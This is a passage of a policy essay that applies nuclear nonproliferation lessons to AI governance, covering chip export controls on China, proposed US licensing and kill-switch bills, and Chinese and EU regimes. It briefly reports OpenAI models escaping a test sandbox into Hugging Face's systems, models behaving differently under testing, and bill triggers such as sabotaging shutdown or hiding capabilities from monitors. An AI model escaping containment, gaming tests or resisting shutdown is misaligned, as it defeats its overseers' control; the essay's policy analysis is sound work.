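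Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, since they measured different things. Training and fuel-cycle projects give a country lasting skills, while a finished power station makes it depend on foreign suppliers, who can stop deliveries. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A power programme also attracts inspectors and spies. Miller therefore thinks the link between energy and weapons is weak partly because governments feared it and put controls in place. If so, his result is not a reason for suppliers to drop the controls.

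### Sanctions and the states that never tried

Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions should be judged by the governments they deter, rather than by the targets they are imposed on. Sanctions have a poor reputation because those targets so often carry on. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 16 that depend on American trade or protection. The other four go ahead, and none gives up when the United States imposes sanctions. Sanctions would appear to have failed in all four cases where they were imposed, although the threat of them had deterred 16 of the 20 governments.

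Selection can make threats look less effective than they are, because the governments that a threat deters never appear among the cases, which leaves those where it was most likely to fail. In studies of nuclear assistance, selection may instead make the effect of assistance look stronger than it is, because governments that already want weapons seek out the help.

Miller tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, using a global sample from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Congress made the threat believable with new laws in the late 1970s. Miller found that fewer states started programmes after that, and that the decline was steepest among states that depended on the United States, which is consistent with the threat working. Sanctions imposed since then have not stopped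 programmes already under way, and the states that still pursued weapons were insulated regimes with little to lose.

Alliances could explain some of this pattern, because the states that depend most on the United States are often the ones it protects. But South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes while they depended on American protection, before the threat of sanctions was well established, so protection alone was not enough to prevent them. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller also used Taiwan and Pakistan to show that the threat can stop an existing programme only if the government depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it started.

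Timing is a more serious weakness. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in the same decade as the sanctions laws, so either could explain a decline after the late 1970s. Julia Macdonald made this point about Miller's later book in a set of reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thought that Miller neglected the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to keep its allies from getting the bomb. Both still found the evidence for sanctions convincing. Fuhrmann, who also took part, observed that the book implies there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without American policy. Nobody can check that number, since it includes countries that decided not to build the bomb, often in private.

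The threat of sanctions deters a government only if it expects to avoid them by complying. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States was weakening its own threat by continuing to punish adversaries, including Iran and Libya, after they had limited their nuclear programmes.

### Centrifuges that nobody noticed

Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In the 1970s the United States tried to block or restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it succeeded at least partly in all five cases. Pakistan still built a bomb, using the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from Urenco.

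Scott Kemp studied the history of centrifuge programmes and argued in 2014 that a country with fairly modest technical skills could design and run its own centrifuges without stealing the technology. Most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves did so undetected. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off almost nothing that a satellite or sensor would pick up, so neither export controls nor routine monitoring of nuclear power stations would reliably reveal it.

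Iraq came close to showing that a state could get around supplier controls. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret. By Miller's account, it was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. In 1983 the CIA had found no identifiable weapons programme there. It was watching reactor sales, which suppliers controlled, and thought Iraq could get a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor.

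Kemp's evidence shows what states can do, but not how many would do it. A history of programmes also provides little evidence about countries that gave up at the design stage. Libya had money and Khan's help, but had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned its programme in 2003. Making centrifuges may therefore be easy for an organised state with good engineers but hard for others. If Kemp is broadly right, export controls delay weapons programmes, and the number of nuclear powers has stayed low mainly because most governments that could build a bomb have chosen not to. In that case, threats and alliances matter more than the supply of parts.

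### Lost and stolen material

The IAEA collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that someone has lost, stolen, smuggled or found in the wrong place. Governments reported 147 incidents for 2024, close to the usual number, and three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Since 1993 they have reported about 4,400 incidents, of which about 350 probably had such a connection.

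Very few of the trafficking cases involved anything useful for a nuclear bomb. About a dozen involved highly enriched uranium, mostly in small amounts. One of the largest seizures, in Prague in 1994, was 2.7 kilograms, roughly a ninth of what a first-generation bomb would need. Many of the other incidents involved medical and industrial radioactive sources, which governments guard much less strictly.

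This is encouraging, but governments report voluntarily and can report only what somebody noticed. Few reports could mean that guards stopped thefts or missed them, and an increase could reflect more crime or better detectors at borders. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear bomb, which is probably better evidence that guarding nuclear material has worked, although few groups have tried to build one.

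### Telling military use from civilian use

States were willing to let nuclear inspectors in, an advantage that controls on other technologies may lack. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that two features of a technology help explain why governments agree to limit some weapons and not others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

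When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. When the technology is everywhere, looking closely also reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Governments can usually cope with one of these problems but seldom with both. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and counted some of them twice because they changed over time, which gave 29 cases:

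| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 and early satellites (2 cases): agreements with few obstacles | Nuclear and chemical technology and four others (6 cases): agreements possible, often with close inspection |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft, tanks and others (16 cases): agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970 (5 cases): almost no agreements |

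Missiles and satellites provide the best evidence, because the ease of telling military from civilian uses changed over time for both. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but both countries used the same rockets and launch sites for space flight. The Americans wanted inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets did not, so the two sides could agree on limits without inspectors. Satellites became harder to tell apart. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit at a time when American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for. Three later attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

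Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so inspectors have to go inside a uranium plant. Because the technology has few uses, they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from the country's nuclear industry, but they did not mention any risk to its wider defences, and West Germany accepted inspection.

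The pattern is persuasive, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored the technologies, and one of the four boxes contains only two cases and another only five. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception in the worst box, but it has no inspection system, which fits their argument. Political distrust also contributed to the failure of the anti-satellite talks, though it is hard to say how much.

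Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the category of technology that is hardest to control by agreement. The same model can help a bank write software or help an army choose targets, and no one can tell which from outside the data centre. Inspectors would need to see how the system works. Because companies and armed forces are putting AI into many other products and weapons, what inspectors learned could expose weaknesses in systems the agreement does not cover. Vaynman and Volpe suggest making rules about what states do with such technology instead of what they own, but note that other states could then respond only after the damage.

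Their argument applies less clearly to chips, because they left out components such as microprocessors. The chips that train frontier models are a tiny fraction of all chips and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. By that measure they have few uses, as uranium does, although nobody can tell from a chip whether the model it is training will be used as a tutor or a weapon. An agreement on chips could therefore resemble nuclear safeguards, with close inspection that states might accept. But inspectors would have to count the chips and check their workload without seeing the models, because the models contain the secrets that states and companies most want to protect.

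### Chip controls on China

The United States can impose chip controls without China's agreement, but smugglers have got some chips through. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or under 4% of the middle estimate for 2024. Either the estimate is too high or most smuggling goes unpunished. China has also bought many chips legally since then, so the 2024 estimate is a poor guide to how many American chips it has now.

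The gap in computing capacity between China and the United States suggests that the controls have had an effect. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia does, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller. Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without controls, but restrictions on the machines and foreign factories that make advanced chips have surely made catching up harder.

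The gap between models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general sale in early December. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind on the same measure, so China led in open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

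These findings are compatible because a model's performance rises slowly with computing power. Suppose the computing power behind leading models grows fivefold a year, and better methods cut what a given level of performance requires to a third each year. A laboratory with a fixed fraction of the leader's computing power then falls behind by:

lag in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(5 × 3)

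If the follower has 7% of the leader's computing power, or about one-fourteenth, its models would be only about a year behind, even if it got no other help.

The measured lag is shorter still. Chinese laboratories have been able to rent chips abroad, learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models. Training a model also takes only part of a country's computing capacity, so a laboratory can put most of its chips into one good model and leave fewer for other uses. The comparison covers only models that customers can use. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the true gap is wider than Raschka's figure.

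A shortage of chips matters more when a laboratory wants to run its models. Each extra customer or AI agent needs computing power, and so does each experiment towards the next model. The controls have therefore probably limited how much AI China can use more than they have limited the quality of its best model. That helps a good deal against an army or an economy running AI on a huge scale, but much less against a single model that can help a hacker anywhere, because a published model needs only a few chips to do harm. The controls have delayed that danger by months at most, which may still be enough time to repair some of the software that such a model could attack.

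Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese laboratories might have caught up or gone ahead, but they would also have had less reason to buy from Huawei, whose customers now help it improve. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, was already using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to handle a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. American export licences will matter less to Chinese companies if Huawei can take on more of this work.

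## Proposed laws for approving, auditing and stopping advanced AI

Export controls on chips limit who can build advanced AI, but they put no safety duties on the American companies that build most of it. By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed bills that ranged from requiring a registration form to imposing a ban, but none had become law. China and the European Union (EU) already had systems in force, and only China's required permission before launch.

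### Where a licence could attach

A law could require a company to get permission before it trains a model, lets its own staff use it, releases it, or does any frontier work at all.

| Permission needed before | What the company submits | What officials decide | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned computing power, security measures, and plans for testing and stopping the model | Whether the company is ready for the model it expects to get | Train abroad, or split the work into runs that each stay below the threshold |
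| Internal use | Test results and a plan for containing the model | Whether the company can keep control of it | Describe ordinary use as testing |
| Release | The model, test results and safeguards against misuse | Whether the public can use it at acceptable risk | Keep the best model in-house, or offer it to thousands of customers as a "trial" |
| Any frontier work | Security, staff, finances and safety record | Whether officials can trust the company with such models | Move the work to a new company |

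Officials would decide on a training licence before the model's weights exist, so refusing one could prevent a dangerous model from being stolen. But they would have little evidence of what the model could do. Developers can forecast a model's average performance from smaller models, but they are much worse at forecasting particular skills, such as hacking. Officials would therefore mostly be assessing the company's preparations.

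Checks before release come too late to prevent accidents during a developer's internal testing. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test system and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, with safeguards reduced, and that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Requiring a licence for internal use might not have prevented the break-in either, because a company has to run a model to test it. Officials could, however, require the company to prove that its test system is secure before running the model.

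A release licence gives officials the best evidence because they can examine the finished model, but the review delays its release. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind, as Raschka calculated, a six-month review would hold back an American model until anyone could download something as good. A company licence avoids a wait for each model, but a well-run company can still train a dangerous one. Combining a company licence with a check before internal use would probably catch more of the dangerous models than a release licence alone, because it would cover models that companies never sell.

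### Which models a licence should cover

Most proposals use training compute, because a developer can estimate it in advance:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but below the 10<sup>26</sup> in the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

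A low threshold can require many people to get a licence. The campaign group ControlAI proposes one licence for training a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another for data centres that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. About 50 of Nvidia's H200 chips can reach the data centre threshold at 8-bit precision. A data centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so most sites that needed a licence could not train a frontier model in a useful time.

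Compute thresholds also go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now will take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the rules to a dangerous model trained with less compute. The bill also would not count a large model's compute when a developer trains a small model on its answers.

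Capability is a more direct measure of risk than compute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists among their common elements capability thresholds, the points at which a skill would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. But a company can measure a capability only after training, and these companies chose their own thresholds. It is probably better to use compute to decide which models to examine, and then use capability to decide what to do about them.

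Lawmakers can spare small firms by basing duties on company size. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Obernolte's office argues that tying duties to heavy spending on AI lets smaller developers get on with their work. Revenue is a worse measure than spending. The bill's main duties apply only to developers with both high spending and high revenue, so an investor-funded laboratory with $20 billion to spend and almost no sales could build a frontier model and still escape them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier draft went further and would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

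### Models that anyone can already download

A government cannot use a licence to recall a model after its developer has published the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that releases the weights of an existing model might have to publish a new risk report but would not need approval. The bill's emergency orders would cover altered versions of a banned model and later models trained on its outputs. They would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could go on using them.

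A foreign developer with no American business could ignore the law. The government could forbid American cloud companies to run that developer's models, which would stop a bank from using them but not a criminal with a few chips. So it makes sense to set a higher standard for publishing weights than for selling access to a model, since officials can reverse a mistaken decision to allow access. For models already in circulation, the remaining defence is to fix the software and other systems that the models could help someone attack.

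### Approval before release

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed plan for approving AI models much as governments approve drugs and aircraft. Only the largest projects would need approval, first before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador lists several difficulties, including deciding what standards a model must meet before release, running tests that officials can rely on, and catching companies that deploy without permission.

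American drug regulation also has two stages, a veto followed by a licence. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must tell the Food and Drug Administration, and it can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it needs the agency's approval, based on trials showing that the drug is safe and works. An AI law could similarly give officials a veto over training, when they know little about the system, and require a licence for release, when they can test it.

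Aircraft regulators approve a design and then check that each aircraft matches it. Their standard is that a failure that would destroy a large airliner should have a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of flight. AI has no equivalent number and no agreed way to calculate one. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a company's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. In 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the plane's flight-control software.

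Reactor licensing is the least suitable approach for AI. NuScale's technical review took 42 months, and developers would replace a frontier model several times in that period. All three regulators also test things that behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, while some AI models now behave differently during tests.

Companies have supported parts of this approach at different times. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Testing becomes a licence only if the company must wait for approval, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act as a full licensing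 regime in which independent organisations, not the government, carry out the evaluations.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, launched the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three groups, each with the duties of the groups above it in this table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
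|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

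As with a licence, a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model without a current registration filing, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a company that files the form and pays the fee. The form requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions.

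The Under Secretary would set minimum rules for the safety frameworks, which describe how a developer finds and reduces catastrophic risks. The annual auditor would check whether the company follows its framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and everything else the company does are good enough. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that is enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

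"Good enough" means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected harm is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year, so a verifier could pass it. An aircraft regulator would never accept a 1% chance of a crash, however profitable the route. The people who gain from the model may also differ from those it puts at risk.

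The company chooses and pays its verifier. Only a handful of developers would be in the top group, so a verifier that lost one customer could lose a large part of its income. To offset this, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, and takes away the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe. It also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits, which should attract more of them but gives them one less reason to be careful.

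There may also be too few people who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that similar proposals from OpenAI depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to develop. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), a campaign group, suggests starting with government examiners and adding private verifiers only when the market for them is strong enough to resist capture by the companies. That order seems better, though the government would have to find the same scarce experts.

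### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill's strongest power is a veto that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

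The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on preliminary evidence, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, so if the company applied on the tenth day and the decision took the full 30 days, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings.

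Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks without an ordinary court hearing. This is harsh, but an order that a court could suspend on the first day would be little use in an emergency, and the expiry date limits the damage from a mistake. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

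The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export rule against two of Anthropic's models. Officials might still be able to use such a rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

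Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the biggest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million to rent. At $2.50 an hour for a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations per second, $100 million buys about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. As computing gets cheaper, the amount needed to reach the threshold will rise unless officials change the dollar figure.

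**Trigger.** The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that one of these has already happened outside structured testing:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
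- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This definition is narrower than the sponsors' description. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" and gives two examples, neither of which clearly meets the definition. The attack on Hugging Face began during structured testing, so the department would have to argue that the testing ended once the models got out. The other example, the hacking ability of Anthropic's models, is an ability rather than an incident. Yet the last item on the list is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that deletes a file it was supposed to leave alone.

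The Secretary acts through the director of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can block the order. The order must be proportionate and can range from suspending one user's access to shutting the system down. The company must then preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where feasible and report its compliance. The department checks that the company has complied and reports to Congress.

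A company that ignores an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Most other violations, such as having no shutdown capability, carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

**Appeal.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

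A shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, so a system would stay off until the Secretary or a court acted. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, makes officials justify a shutdown again every 90 days. One advantage of the Kill Switch Act is that it makes companies build and maintain the means of shutting down, since an order is useless if nobody at the company can carry it out.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

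*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) circulated anonymously in November. It reads like a policy outline from a politician's office, but it names no sponsor, so its level of support is unknown. It proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is based on the Energy Department's categories of nuclear hazard and the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling different germs.

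The levels would give everyone the same standard, which current company policies do not. But AI models would be harder to sort than nuclear sites, which officials can sort largely by weighing the material in them. Officials would have to judge a model's hazard from tests that may miss something, and the hazard can change when someone trains the model further or gives it new tools. A model might therefore need a new level even if its weights have not changed.

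Federal examiners would also work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, as they do in large banks and nuclear plants. They could see problems before a release, but they would also be exposed to the influence of the people they work beside. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded colleagues hesitating to challenge Goldman Sachs, and journalists published the recordings in 2014. The NRC reduces this risk by normally moving resident inspectors after at most seven years. The framework's larger gap is that it gives examiners no explicit power to stop a release. Its clearest penalties apply to companies that conceal or recklessly ignore risks in AI for defence.

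The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two House Democrats and a Republican, fills that gap. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to start.

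A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Tracking would be a sensible first step, because nobody can enforce a limit on the rate of improvement without an agreed way to measure it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in September 2026. According to a November description in Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike a licensing system, a ban doesn't let officials approve a developer with good safeguards.

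The bill has to cover systems with precursor traits because a ban limited to superintelligence could come too late, but Reason objects that this would criminalize some of today's AI. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be closer to the SAFE AI Act's limits and would leave most existing products alone.

### Where the bills stand

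| Proposal | Main power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Trahan has revised the July bill; Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Schiff has introduced it in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators and a power to block models | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders after an incident | In the House since July |
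| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition | Introduced in September |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels and resident examiners | Unsigned outline, with no bill text |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. In September, senators were also negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would impose a duty of care on companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

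Bills that this Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants any AI law to include federal testing. President Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes.

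### China's registration system

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The official term for this registration means "filing", but the company has to wait until officials accept it, so the system works as a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. An app that only uses a registered model goes through a lighter local procedure.

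The company submits its own test results, and officials also question the model. A 2024 technical standard, which a similar national standard replaced in 2025, listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breach of copyright. The company had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. This last requirement is unusual and sensible because it covers the harmless things a control blocks as well as the harmful things it lets through.

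An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the tests the first time without a clear explanation, and that the process took months. The tests mainly check for forbidden content. They do little to show whether a model can help an expert make a weapon, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses internally or offers only abroad.

### The EU's duties on the most capable models

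The EU's AI Act lets a company launch a general-purpose model without permission. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the company can argue that it does not. If the presumption stands, the company must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
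- assess and reduce serious risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its weights from theft.

The duties began in August 2025 and apply even to models whose weights are published. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which gives it a veto after launch. Most leading Western developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model at about the time they launch it.

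In Europe, a company's model can stay on sale even if officials never read its report, while in China it can't launch until they approve it. The EU asks more useful questions about catastrophic risk, but its system depends on officials noticing a problem in time. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which shows that a country can require permission and still produce very strong models. This only weakly supports an American licence, because checking a chatbot's answers for forbidden content is probably much quicker than finding out whether a model can hack into a power station.

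## How the United States came to review AI models before release in 2026

In 2026, no American law required companies to get permission before releasing an AI model. Yet in June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Many people call the result de facto licensing, a licensing system that exists in practice but was not created by statute.

### The testing agreements

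The government's testing of unreleased models began as a partnership. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. A NIST unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now runs the tests, and the companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for making the results public and left out some leading developers.

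President Trump at first reduced federal oversight of AI. On his first day in office in 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses. Voluntary testing continued, and in spring 2026 the Commerce Department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that voluntary testing made coercive powers unnecessary, which is true as long as companies act on what the testers find.

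### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive use, though the government had not ordered this restriction. Mythos alarmed officials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities, and the government could not count on every developer to be as cautious as Anthropic.

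White House officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models. Some of those officials wanted the government to see each model first, but without the power to block its release.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work at about the same time.

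*Anthropic Sues Department of Defense Over Supply-Chain-Risk Designation* reports that a White House spokesperson, Liz Huston, told WIRED that the military would obey the Constitution and not "any woke AI company's terms of service", and that technology executives would not hold the armed forces hostage to their ideology. It is reasonable to want elected officials, rather than a supplier, to decide how the military works. But the Pentagon could have protected that principle by buying from someone else, which it was also doing. The supply-chain-risk label went further by treating the company itself as a security threat.

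Anthropic sued the Trump administration in two courts in March. It argued that the government had punished it for its views on AI safety, in breach of the First Amendment, and had applied the law on supply chain risks to something it does not cover, as OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported. Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google supported the company, telling the court that existing AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Lawyers who spoke to WIRED expected the case to be difficult for Anthropic, because the rules on such labels allow little room for appeal. The administration was still defending the label in court that summer.

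Anthropic's limits resembled the consent rights that supplier states keep over nuclear fuel. Like a supplier state, the company could stop deliveries, but its customer was the government, which had other powers over it. Another department used one of those powers in June.

### The order that Trump cancelled in May

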